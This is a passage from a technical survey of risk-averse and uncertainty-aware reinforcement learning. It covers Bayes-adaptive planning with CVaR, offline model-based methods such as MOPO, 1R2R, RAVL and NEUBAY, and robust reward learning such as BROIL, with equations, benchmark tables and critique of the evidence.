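The objectives so far treat the agent's uncertainty as fixed for the length of its plan. An agent that learns from the results of its actions can do better. Suppose it will act 100 times and can switch between A and B. If it tries B first, it finds out whether the bad model is true. With probability two thirds, it receives 15 and stays with B, for a total of 1,500. Otherwise, it receives 0 and switches to A, for an expected total of 990. The average is 1,330, compared with 1,000 for always choosing A.

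A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* builds this learning into the planning problem. Each state includes the history of observations, which determines the posterior over models. The probability of the next state is an average over that posterior. The best policy for this larger process gathers information exactly when the expected gain in later reward exceeds the reward given up to obtain it.

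Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total return in this process. In the example, CVaR at one third is 990 for trying B first and about 891 for always choosing A, so even this cautious agent tries B. If CVaR were instead taken across models, using each model's expected total, it would be 990 for trying B first and 1,000 for always choosing A. That agent would always choose A, giving up an average gain of 330 to avoid risking a loss of 10.

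The adversary of the CVaR definition now has two kinds of probability to distort. Rigter and colleagues prove that it shares one budget between them:

$$\delta(M)\;\xi_1\,\xi_2 \cdots \xi_H \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha},$$

where $\delta(M)$ is the factor by which it raises the probability of model $M$, and $\xi_t$ is the factor for the transition at step $t$. An adversary that triples the probability of a bad model at $\alpha = 1/3$ can't also make bad luck more likely within that model. The user therefore needs to choose only $\alpha$, and the method protects against whichever combination of bad model and bad luck is most harmful.

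Planning in this game takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length and the adversary can choose from infinitely many distortions. Rigter and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on promising sequences of actions, and Bayesian optimisation to propose distortions. One test was a betting game in which the agent starts with 10 units of money and bets up to 10 in each of six rounds. The agent doesn't know its probability of winning, but its prior over that probability has a mean of 10/11.

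| Method | Level it optimises | Computing time (seconds) | CVaR at that level | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 3% | 18 | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| Value iteration on the full problem | 3% | 8,621 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Value iteration on the average model | 3% | 62 | 0.00 | 15.72 |
| Tree search | 20% | 79 | 20.09 | 46.84 |
| Value iteration on the full problem | 20% | 8,621 | 20.77 | 44.15 |
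| Value iteration on the average model | 20% | 62 | 19.33 | 39.86 |
| Risk-neutral tree search | Average | 14 | 59.36 | 59.36 |

At the 3% level, the agent that plans with the average model goes broke in its worst cases because it treats the rounds as independent. Under its model, the chance of losing the first three rounds is 0.08%. Under the prior it is 3.5%, since one early loss makes an unfavourable game more likely. The agents that account for this protect their 10 units by hardly betting. At the 20% level, the three cautious methods have similar CVaRs, with standard errors of about 1. Compared with the risk-neutral agent, whose CVaR is 17.07, the cautious tree search ends with about 3 more units in bad cases but over 12 fewer on average.

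In a second test, which involved navigating a road network, value iteration on the full problem was infeasible. At the 3% level, tree search took about four minutes per episode, while a policy-gradient method did slightly better but took over ten hours to train. At the 20% level, the policy-gradient method did worse than tree search. In both tests, Rigter and colleagues drew the true environment from the agent's own prior, so the results don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. The algorithm must also compute a posterior at every node of the search tree, which rules out complex priors such as those for neural networks.

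### Nested risk measures

Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use one risk measure for luck and another for model uncertainty. The *inner* measure scores the outcomes within each model, and the *outer* measure scores the results across models:

$$\rho_{\text{outer}}\big(\rho_{\text{inner}}(Z \mid M)\big).$$

The motivating example is a policymaker who wants to raise the incomes of the poorest 5% but is unsure of the income distribution. CVaR of the total would average the lowest 5% of incomes after pooling all the plausible distributions, and most of those incomes might come from one pessimistic distribution. The nested version first finds the average income of the poorest 5% under each distribution, then averages these figures over, for example, the less favourable half of the distributions. The policymaker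 can therefore choose which incomes matter separately from how much doubt about the data to allow for.

For sequential problems, Han and colleagues apply both measures at every step to keep the objective time-consistent. But this allows the worst model to change from one step to the next, much as TS1 rollouts switch between ensemble members. Suppose one model predicts a cost of 10 at the first step and 0 at the second, and another predicts 0 and then 10. The total is 10 under either model, but taking the worst model at each step gives 20.

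The computation starts by drawing $N$ transition functions from the posterior. For CVaR, each update sorts the possible next states under every drawn function and then sorts the $N$ results. With $|\mathcal{S}|$ states and $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, one round of updates takes on the order of

$$|\mathcal{A}|\,N\,|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}|\log|\mathcal{S}| + \log N\big)$$

operations. Ordinary value iteration takes about $|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{S}|^2$. With 100 states and 1,000 samples, the nested version therefore costs several thousand times as much. It also needs a finite list of states, so it doesn't extend directly to robots or language models.

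In one experiment, the agent saw the number of heads among ten coins and could bet on whether the next toss would bring more or fewer. Each coin came up heads 60% of the time in training. With the true probabilities and no risk aversion, the best policy always bet unless there were exactly six heads. With an inner CVaR at the 20% level, it bet only when there were at most one or at least eight heads. Han and colleagues then tested trained policies with other coins, whose chance of heads ranged from 30% to 90%. Using CVaR instead of the average as the outer measure lowered the worst-case cost in both this task and an inventory task.

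The outer measure mattered mainly early in training, because as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the training environment and the models stop disagreeing. Yet the agent has learned nothing about how the coins might change after deployment. Han and colleagues suggest stopping training early for more robustness, which amounts to keeping the posterior wide enough to cover such changes.

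In a test on historical market data, the outer CVaR did worse than the outer average. An agent hedging two stock-index options lost 401 yuan on one and 190 on the other with CVaR, compared with 96 and 99 with the average. The standard Black–Scholes strategy lost 455 and 253. Each figure comes from a single price history, so the comparison cannot show whether CVaR would have limited the loss in a worse market.

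### Does uncertainty about the model deserve extra caution?

A Bayesian can object to any objective that penalises epistemic uncertainty more than ordinary randomness. In expected-utility theory, a cautious agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[U(Z)]$ with a concave utility function $U$. Only the overall probability of each return matters, so a one-third chance of zero return is equally bad whether it comes from a die roll or from doubt about the model. In a single choice between A and B, an agent that wanted to avoid bad outcomes would choose B, which has a one-third chance of zero return, but the across-models objective picks A, which has a one-half chance.

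Long-term caution doesn't require a special term either. An agent that scores its total return by entropic risk with $b = 0.1$ prefers B for one episode, where B scores 7.3 and A scores 5.7. If it has to commit to one action for 100 episodes, it prefers A, which scores 566 to B's 11, because the utility function already accounts for the possibility that B fails every time. If it can learn, it tries B first, which scores 572. Extra aversion to epistemic uncertainty would discourage that useful experiment.

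Chen and Bowling note that the policy with the highest expected utility over unknown parameters may still risk intolerably poor performance. They treat the return as the utility, so a Bayesian could answer that a more concave utility function would solve the problem. The case for separate measures of uncertainty is partly practical. Han and colleagues concede that a single notion of uncertainty could in principle cover both kinds, but defend separate measures as more intuitive and easier to interpret. A regulator, for instance, may want an acceptable average result under every plausible model, which is a requirement on models rather than on individual outcomes.

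A stronger reply is that the objection assumes the posterior can be trusted. B's average return matches A's only if the bad model has a probability of one third. If the true probability is one half, B's average return falls to 7.5. CVaR across models protects against such errors. By the adversary's definition, CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the lowest average return possible if the posterior has understated the probability of any model by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$. Extra aversion to epistemic uncertainty is then an allowance for errors in the posterior. A Bayesian would prefer to correct the posterior, but an ensemble of five networks offers little basis for doing so.

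The allowance covers only models in the posterior, so it can't correct a mistake that all five networks share. If the posterior is already accurate, the allowance only reduces performance, as it did for the agent that avoided B and lost 330 units. A sensible $\alpha$ therefore depends on how wrong the uncertainty estimate could be where the policy will act.

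## Learning cautious policies from fixed data

Exact planning over many plausible models is feasible only for small problems. For robots with continuous states and actions, researchers usually train a policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and build caution into the model's rollouts. Caution matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent can't collect new data to correct an overly optimistic prediction.

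### Penalising uncertain predictions

MOPO, which Yu and colleagues published in 2020, lowers the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. It works as follows:

1. Fit an ensemble of probabilistic networks to the dataset. Each network predicts the next state and the reward.
2. Pick a state from the dataset and generate a short rollout from it. The current policy chooses the actions, and a randomly chosen network predicts each step.
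3. Subtract $\lambda u(s,a)$ from each predicted reward, where $u$ is an uncertainty score and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
4. Update the policy with Soft Actor-Critic on a mixture of real and generated transitions, then return to step 2.

The penalty comes from a lower bound on the true return. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in the real environment, $\hat J(\pi)$ for its expected return in the model, and $V^\pi(s)$ for its expected return in the real environment from state $s$ onward. If the rewards are known, the gap between the two returns is exactly

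$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T}[V^\pi(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}[V^\pi(s')],$$

where $\hat{\mathbb{E}}$ averages over rollouts in the model. $G$ is the amount by which one wrong prediction inflates the value of the next state. The agent doesn't know $V^\pi$, but if every reward lies between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, then $V^\pi$ lies within $\pm r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This gives

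$$|G(s,a)| \le \frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\, d(s,a).$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the distance between the predicted and real distributions of the next state. It is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with values between −1 and 1, so it is 0 for a perfect prediction and 2 if the distributions don't overlap.

Now suppose that $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as $d(s,a)$ everywhere. With $\lambda = \gamma r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, the penalised return in the model can't exceed the true return:

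$$J(\pi) \;\ge\; \hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(R(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

The policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises this penalised return also has a guarantee relative to every other policy:

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \max_\pi \Big\{ J(\pi) - 2\lambda\,\hat{\mathbb{E}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t u(s_t,a_t)\Big]\Big\}.$$

The model should be fairly accurate along the path of the policy that collected the data, so $\hat\pi$ should not be much worse than that policy, but the guarantee can still allow a sizeable loss. For example, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $r_{\max} = 1$, the highest possible return is 100 and $\lambda$ is 99. If $u$ is 0.001 at every step, its discounted sum is 0.1 and the allowed loss is nearly 20.

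The guarantee also requires $u$ to bound the model's real error at every state and action, including those outside the dataset. Ensemble scores, including the largest predicted variance that MOPO uses, don't ensure this. Tuning $\lambda$ can't compensate for a score that is close to zero where the model is wrong.

To see how much a better score would help, Yu and colleagues used the true prediction error as the penalty, which is possible only in a simulator. They tested two tasks from D4RL, a standard collection of datasets from simulated robots, and two tasks that need behaviour absent from the data. One of the latter rewards a half-cheetah for jumping, but the data show it running. The table gives average returns.

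| Penalty | Half-cheetah, running | Walker | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 6,406 | 1,916 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 1,924 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| None | 6,409 | 1,421 | −981 | 19 |
| True error | 6,984 | not measured | 3,819 | not measured |

Using the true error instead of the score raised the return by 9% on one task and lowered it by 5% on the other. Yu and colleagues take the small gap as a sign that their score works well. The evidence is thin because it covers only two tasks and compares final returns, not the accuracy of the scores.

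On the ordinary half-cheetah task, removing the penalty left the average return unchanged but raised the standard deviation across training runs from 35 to 429. The penalty mattered far more on the two unfamiliar tasks. With it, the jumping half-cheetah earned more than twice the 1,809 return of the best recorded trajectory. This generalisation had limits, as the ant could learn to run at 45 degrees to its recorded direction but not at 60 or 90 degrees.

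### Hard limits and adversarial models

MOReL, from the same year, ends a rollout when uncertainty exceeds a threshold instead of applying a gradual penalty. Suppose a robot can earn a reward of 5 by a familiar route, or 10 by crossing two steps of unfamiliar floor. If MOPO deducts 2 for each unfamiliar step, crossing earns 6, so the robot crosses. With MOReL, a rollout across the unfamiliar floor ends before the robot receives the 10, so the robot keeps to the familiar route.

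Yu and colleagues consider the gradual penalty an advantage because it lets the policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. But if the model wrongly predicted a reward of 1,000 beyond the unfamiliar floor, a deduction of 4 would not stop the robot, whereas a threshold would. Neither method helps if the score does not identify the floor as unfamiliar.

RAMBO, an earlier method by Rigter and colleagues, trains the policy to raise the return and the dynamics model to produce transitions that lower it. The estimated value of an action then depends on how bad its outcomes could be without contradicting the data. This makes RAMBO closely related to robust Markov decision processes.

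### Reweighting the next state

1R2R, a later method by Rigter and colleagues, also generates pessimistic transitions, but uses a risk measure to determine how pessimistic they are. At every step of a rollout, the algorithm draws ten candidate next states from the ensemble and ranks them by estimated value. It then reweights the candidates towards low values and samples the next state using the new weights. With CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$, each of the five worst candidates gets a probability of one fifth and the others get zero. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the algorithm discards the best candidate and chooses evenly among the other nine. This mild setting worked best on nine of the twelve standard D4RL datasets.

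The reweighting treats noise and disagreement between the networks alike. For one-dimensional Gaussian predictions, Rigter and colleagues calculate their combined effect. Let each network predict a next state with standard deviation $\sigma_A$, let the networks' means have standard deviation $\sigma_E$ around $\mu_0$, and let the value change by $K$ for each unit of change in the state. The value of a randomly drawn next state is then Gaussian with variance

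$$K^2\big(\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2\big),$$

and its CVaR is

$$V(\mu_0) - \frac{|K|\sqrt{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_E^2}}{\alpha\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12\,\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)^2\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $K = 1$, $\sigma_A = 1$, $\sigma_E = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the CVaR lies about 3.9 below the mean. If more data reduced $\sigma_E$ to zero, the deduction would fall to about 1.8.

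If the robot's exact position has no effect on its future return, the factor $K$ is zero and so is the deduction, however uncertain the position is. MOPO would still penalise that uncertainty, because its score does not depend on the value function.

1R2R optimises a dynamic risk measure, so its deductions for risk add up from step to step. In the earlier example, a robot moves forward by an unknown distance, about which the ensemble is uncertain by 0.1 per step. If the value is the distance covered and $\alpha$ is 0.1, 1R2R deducts about 0.18 per step, or 4.4 over 25 steps. This is the right amount for a persistent model error, which gives the final position a standard deviation of 2.5, because a single CVaR across models would also deduct 4.4. If the 0.1 came from independent noise, the final position would have a standard deviation of only 0.5, and a single CVaR would deduct 0.9. 1R2R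 would still deduct 4.4, so it overstates the risk from independent noise.

Rigter and colleagues acknowledge that dynamic risk is hard to interpret and can be too conservative. They use it because a static measure would probably require reweighting whole trajectories, and long model rollouts accumulate errors. Their evaluation uses static CVaR, which differs from the objective the agent trains on. Half of each training batch also consists of real transitions without reweighting, which moves the algorithm further from its stated objective.

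### 1R2R on deterministic and noisy tasks

Rigter and colleagues compared 1R2R with two earlier risk-sensitive methods, ORAAC and CODAC. Both learn a distribution of returns from the dataset without a dynamics model. ORAAC keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour, and CODAC lowers the estimated returns of unfamiliar actions.

The standard D4RL tasks are deterministic, so this part of the comparison uses only average returns. Scores run from about 0 for a random policy to about 100 for an expert. On the "medium" datasets, which come from a partly trained policy, 1R2R scored 74.5 on the half-cheetah, 80.2 on the hopper and 63.9 on the walker. On the same tasks, ORAAC scored 38.5, 29.6 and 45.5, and CODAC scored 62.8, 63.9 and 84.0. RAMBO, which is not designed to be risk-averse, beat 1R2R on all three with 77.6, 92.8 and 86.9.

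Risk aversion matters more when outcomes vary. In a currency-exchange task, the agent has to convert 100 units before a deadline while the exchange rate fluctuates. In a simulated HIV treatment, the effects of two drugs vary from step to step. In the other tests, random forces push a hopper or a walker and can make it fall.

The next table shows CVaR at the 10% level, followed by the average return. Each robot row is an average over four datasets. "Replay" data contain everything recorded while the medium policy was learning, and "medium-expert" data mix the medium policy with an expert. CQL is a risk-neutral, model-free method that lowers the values of actions outside the data.

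| Test | 1R2R | CODAC | ORAAC | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 64.0 / 78.8 | 67.6 / 74.0 | 0 / 0 | 41.7 / 89.4 |
| HIV treatment | 53.9 / 73.5 | 26.7 / 59.9 | 0.5 / 6.6 | 27.2 / 63.5 |
| Noisy robots, medium | 31.2 / 62.8 | 32.4 / 57.6 | 13.2 / 31.2 | 36.8 / 64.6 |
| Noisy robots, replay | 42.9 / 84.0 | 34.4 / 61.0 | 7.0 / 21.3 | 31.5 / 68.7 |
| Noisy robots, medium-expert | 36.6 / 67.6 | 36.5 / 84.4 | 10.7 / 26.7 | 58.9 / 98.4 |

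1R2R clearly outperforms ORAAC, but its advantage over CODAC depends on the task. 1R2R is close to the best method on three of the four medium datasets but far behind on the walker with strong noise, where it scores 19.4 and CQL scores 43.1. On medium-expert data, CQL does much better than 1R2R both on average and in bad cases, although CQL is not explicitly risk-averse. Rigter and colleagues point to earlier findings that model-based methods struggle with data from several different policies.

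The currency task shows most clearly that caution can lower average return. Without the reweighting, the average rises from 78.8 to 99.7, but CVaR falls from 64.0 to 31.4. Replacing the ensemble with a single model lowers CVaR only to 61.3, so most of the CVaR gain here comes from aversion to noise. On several robot datasets, by contrast, removing either the reweighting or the ensemble made training diverge.

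An ablation by Rigter and colleagues weakens their conclusion that risk aversion alone is enough to keep a policy near its data. On replay data from the strongly perturbed walker, training only on generated transitions reduced CVaR from 46.0 to 1.8. Real data evidently contribute much of the stability, perhaps because they offset errors in the Gaussian models. Increasing the ensemble from 5 to 15 networks, or the number of candidates from 10 to 50, gave similar or worse results on most of the walker datasets.

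In the experiments, $\alpha$ and the rollout length were also chosen by testing policies in the real environment. Someone with only a fixed dataset couldn't do that, and would probably get lower scores.

### The edge-of-reach problem

MOPO and 1R2R stop their rollouts early to keep prediction errors from building up. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that stopping early creates a different error, in the value estimates at the end of the rollouts. It also argues that much of the benefit credited to uncertainty penalties comes from accidentally suppressing this error.

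These methods learn a function $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the return after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each update uses the estimate for the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor by at most one position per step. The dataset covers positions 0 to 2, and rollouts last two steps. A rollout can reach position 3 on its first step and take its second step from there, so the algorithm updates the values of the actions tried at position 3. A rollout can reach position 4 only on its last step, so the algorithm uses position 4's value to update position 3 but never updates position 4's value.

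If the true values are all zero but the network starts with a value of 50 at position 4, the value at position 3 moves towards 49.5 and the value at position 2 towards 49. The policy then learns to move towards position 4. Because a neural network usually gives neighbouring states similar values, raising the value at position 3 can also raise the value at position 4, and the estimates can grow without limit. All of this can happen even if the dynamics model has no errors.

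Sims and colleagues tested the idea by replacing the learned model with the true simulator and keeping everything else the same. This makes the model perfect, so any penalty on its uncertainty is zero. If model errors were the only problem, performance should improve. The table shows the results for MOBILE, a 2023 method that penalises model uncertainty, and RAVL, the alternative Sims and colleagues propose.

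| Medium or replay dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 101.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

The half-cheetah was nearly unaffected, but the walker failed almost completely. With a learned model and no penalty, the value estimates also exploded on the walker. The model would have had to predict rewards of around $10^8$ to explain estimates that large, but the rewards the agent received in the model stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones.

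Sims and colleagues ran a more direct test on a small navigation problem, in which the agent moved on a plane with known dynamics. Rollouts lasted 10 steps, while full episodes lasted 30. Performance rose, then fell as the policy began to aim for states it could reach only at the last step of a rollout. When they used the correct values for those states, which made up 0.4% of the states over training, performance no longer fell.

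RAVL needs no such knowledge. It trains an ensemble of value functions and uses the lowest estimate in each update:

$$Q_n(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \min_{i} Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

The value functions disagree at states that never receive updates, and their minimum there is low. With a learned model and no penalty on the dynamics, RAVL averages 77.3 over the twelve D4RL robot datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE.

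Older penalties worked because model uncertainty also tends to be high far from the data, where the states at the edge of reach usually lie. Sims and colleagues found a positive correlation between the two. In the MOPO ablation, the true model error is probably also larger far from the data, so a penalty based on it would suppress the edge states too. We therefore can't tell from its success whether MOPO's penalty prevents model exploitation or repairs value estimates.

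The test with true dynamics shows that dynamics penalties serve a second purpose. Their defenders can fairly reply that it doesn't show the penalties fail to prevent the exploitation of model errors, because a perfect model has no errors to exploit. Sims and colleagues note that learned models are very accurate on the main benchmarks, and they describe dynamics error as a separate problem, for which RAVL can be combined with a conventional penalty. A robot with a poor model of its surroundings could need both. RAVL is also a form of pessimism, based on disagreement between value functions instead of dynamics models, so its success is not an argument against caution in general.

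The result is evidence against MOPO's theory as an explanation of the practical algorithm. The lower bound assumes that the policy maximises its return over complete rollouts in the model, while the algorithm uses truncated ones. 1R2R probably has the same weakness. In a deterministic environment with a perfect model, all ten candidate next states would be identical and the reweighting would have no effect.

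### Averaging over models without a penalty

More fundamentally, pessimism may be the wrong objective. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) return to Bayes-adaptive planning. Their method, NEUBAY, maximises the average return over the posterior without an uncertainty penalty.

They illustrate the advantage with a choice between two slot machines. The dataset shows that one pays out half the time and contains nothing about the other. An agent with a strong uncertainty penalty always plays the known machine and wins about 50 times in 100 plays. Suppose the unknown machine pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, with equal probability, and that ten plays are enough to tell which. An agent that tries it first wins about 80 times in the good case. In the bad case, it wins about 2 of the first ten plays, then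 switches to the known machine and wins about 45 of the remaining 90. This agent averages about 63.5 wins, but it wins about 3 fewer times than the cautious agent when the unknown machine is worse.

The approach is harder to apply to robots, because without a penalty nothing holds back the inflated value estimates that Sims and colleagues described. Ni and colleagues found that much longer rollouts can do so. After $H$ steps in the model, the estimate for the starting state is

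$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_j + \gamma^H Q(s_H, a_H).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, overestimating the last state's value by 100 adds about 95 to the starting value after 5 steps, but only about 0.7 after 500. With 500 steps, the estimate depends mostly on the model's predicted rewards, so the model has to stay accurate for longer.

NEUBAY has 100 networks and uses the same one throughout each rollout, as the TS∞ version of PETS does. It also normalises the networks' internal features, which limits how far the predicted state can move in one step. In a test on the half-cheetah, predictions without this normalisation diverged after about ten steps. The policy has a memory of the episode so far, so it can adapt to what it observes.

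NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to decide when to stop a rollout, ending it once the ensemble disagreement exceeds the highest value found in the dataset. MOReL has a similar rule, but it terminates the episode, so the agent receives no further reward and uncertain regions become unattractive. NEUBAY only cuts the rollout short and still counts an estimate of the later return.

On almost all tasks with 1,000-step episodes, a quarter of the rollouts were at least 64 steps long, and on some tasks a quarter were at least 512 steps long. When Ni and colleagues stopped rollouts earlier by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement in the dataset, the average score on the D4RL robot tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the value estimates became far too high.

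### When pessimism still wins

The table gives average scores on the D4RL robot tasks from the comparison by Ni and colleagues, which includes older methods. Each category has three datasets. EDAC applies pessimism to an ensemble of value functions and doesn't use a dynamics model. VIPO, from 2025, penalises inconsistencies in the value function and has the highest overall average in the comparison.

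| Method | Random | Replay | Medium | Medium-expert | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOPO | 25.9 | 87.1 | 73.3 | 95.1 | 70.3 |
| EDAC | 23.4 | 83.1 | 86.7 | 110.6 | 76.0 |
| MOBILE | 29.7 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 112.0 | 80.0 |
| VIPO | 32.0 | 95.1 | 93.6 | 113.6 | 83.6 |
| NEUBAY | 31.9 | 94.0 | 79.7 | 115.0 | 80.1 |

MOPO averages 70.3 in the newer comparison, nearly double the 36.7 in its original paper, probably because of newer datasets and better tuning. Rigter and colleagues used the original scores, so 1R2R's lead over MOPO in their comparison is weak evidence that 1R2R is better. The newer comparison doesn't include 1R2R.

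NEUBAY roughly matches VIPO except on the medium datasets, and the medium hopper dataset alone accounts for the whole overall gap. NEUBAY scores 54.2 on it, compared with 107.7 for VIPO. Adding an uncertainty penalty raised NEUBAY's score there to 105.8, which would have lifted its overall average to about 84.5. But choosing a penalty separately for each dataset requires testing in the real environment.

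Pessimistic methods lead more clearly on other benchmarks. On NeoRL, whose robot data cover a narrower range of behaviour, NEUBAY averages 64.7 and VIPO 73.3. On AntMaze, where an ant-like robot must navigate a maze, NEUBAY averages 28.8, compared with 64.9 for LEQ, the best conservative model-based method. Ni and colleagues attribute NEUBAY's weak maze results to narrow data, contacts that are hard to model, and rewards given only at the goal.

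Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY has the highest average score on seven, though only three of those gains are statistically significant. Ni and colleagues also count how often it is among the best methods, which includes statistical ties:

- 5 of 11 datasets with low-quality behaviour;
- 5 of 7 datasets with behaviour of medium quality and moderate coverage;
- 3 of 15 datasets with behaviour of medium quality and narrow coverage.

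This pattern broadly fits the slot-machine example. If the recorded behaviour is poor, the agent has much to gain from trying something else. If it is decent but narrow, the agent has good actions to copy and little information about the alternatives.

Adding penalties to NEUBAY gives a more controlled comparison, because the rest of the method stays the same. On the D4RL robot tasks, weak penalties barely changed the average score, but the strongest lowered it from 80.1 to 57.4. On NeoRL, every penalty lowered the average, and on the four mazes that NEUBAY could partly solve, even the weakest lowered it from 43.2 to 5.0. But the comparison is biased towards the version without a penalty, because the penalised versions used settings that Ni and colleagues had tuned for it.

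It is also unclear how much learning during deployment helps. An agent without memory, which can't use earlier observations to adapt, still averaged 75.8 on the D4RL robot tasks and scored 66.8 on NeoRL, slightly better than NEUBAY. Long rollouts therefore seem to explain more of the success on these tasks than adaptation does. In the mazes, however, the agent without memory almost always failed.

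These benchmarks measure average scores, which suits an agent that can experiment safely. If trying the unknown slot machine could destroy the robot, that risk would matter more than the lost plays. Ni and colleagues suggest restoring uncertainty penalties in safety-critical settings, but they do not report how NEUBAY performs in its worst episodes.

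## Training a policy against an uncertain reward

An error in a reward model is harder to detect than one in a dynamics model, because the agent never observes the true reward. The agent therefore has to decide in advance how much weight to give the less favourable reward functions in its posterior or ensemble.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

Inverse reward design treats the designer's stated reward as evidence, which leaves a robot uncertain about lava if the designer's test map had none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this posterior with a very cautious planning rule. The robot draws reward weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$ from the posterior and chooses a trajectory $\xi$ by solving

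$$\max_{\xi}\;\min_{i}\; w_i^\top \Phi(\xi),$$

where $\Phi(\xi)$ is the sum of the features along the trajectory.

Suppose a robot can cross an unfamiliar red patch or walk around it. Nine of its ten sampled reward functions treat the patch as ordinary floor and give crossing a return of 10. The tenth treats it as lava and gives −20. Walking around earns 5 under all ten. Crossing has the higher average return, 7 against 5, but a robot that maximizes its worst-case return walks around, because crossing could return −20.

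The probability of the bad reward function affects the rule only by changing how likely that function is to be sampled. If lava had a posterior probability of 1%, ten samples would miss it about 90% of the time, while 1,000 samples would almost certainly include it. The robot's behaviour can therefore change with the number of samples even when its knowledge stays the same.

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) argues that planning for the worst-case reward is often too conservative. A self-driving car should treat a strange object on the road as a hazard, but a robot vacuum's mistake about a strange floor pattern matters much less. The paper's method, BROIL, lets the user choose how cautious the policy should be.

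### Balancing average and worst-case rewards

BROIL starts from a posterior over reward functions, which can come from demonstrations or from inverse reward design. Write $J(\pi, R)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under reward function $R$. The objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[J(\pi,R)\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha\big(J(\pi,R)\big).$$

This applies CVaR across models, so it responds to uncertainty about the reward and not to luck within an episode. (The paper's $\alpha$ is a confidence level near 1, but the formula above keeps $\alpha$ as the fraction of bad outcomes.) In the example with $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst fifth consists of the lava function and one ordinary function, so crossing has a CVaR of −5. Crossing scores $12\lambda - 5$, compared with 5 for walking around, so the robot crosses only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.83.

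For small problems with known dynamics, BROIL finds the best policy exactly. It describes a policy by its occupancies $u$, the discounted number of times the policy takes each action in each state. The return under reward function $R_i$ is then the linear expression $r_i^\top u$. CVaR also has a convenient form for a finite set of samples:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_\alpha(J) = \max_{y}\; \Big\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, y - J)\big] \Big\}.$$

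Together, these turn the problem into a linear program, solvable in polynomial time, whereas optimising a percentile would be NP-hard. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) derives a policy-gradient version of the same objective for continuous states and unknown dynamics.

BROIL scores a policy by its *expected* return under each reward function, so the policy can hedge by acting at random. Suppose a robot can cross either of two patches. One is lava, worth −10, and the other is worth 10, but the robot doesn't know which is lava. Always crossing the same patch has a CVaR of −10 at $\alpha = 0.5$. Choosing a patch by coin flip has an expected return of 0 under both reward functions, so its CVaR is 0, but the robot still crosses lava in half of its episodes. If one crossing would destroy the robot, the user also needs a risk measure on individual episodes.

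BROIL can also score a policy by its return minus the demonstrator's return under the same reward function. If a sampled reward function adds a constant to every step, the constant cancels, which removes the offset problem much as comparing each response with a reference response does. Brown and colleagues report better expected return and robustness than earlier risk-sensitive and risk-neutral methods.

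### Risk-averse policies from human comparisons

The linear program doesn't scale to a simulated robot with many joints. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*, train neural networks for this case. Their method, UA-PbRL, learns from a fixed set of comparisons between trajectories, with a particular focus on trajectories that people have rarely compared.

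UA-PbRL defines a trajectory's reward as the log odds of beating an average trajectory. It models the probability of winning with a Beta distribution whose two parameters act like counts of wins and losses. With a uniform prior, a trajectory that won 3 of 4 comparisons has an estimated winning probability of 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.18, while one that won 75 of 100 has an estimate of 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A neural network approximates these Beta distributions, which UA-PbRL uses as a prior when fitting the rewards.

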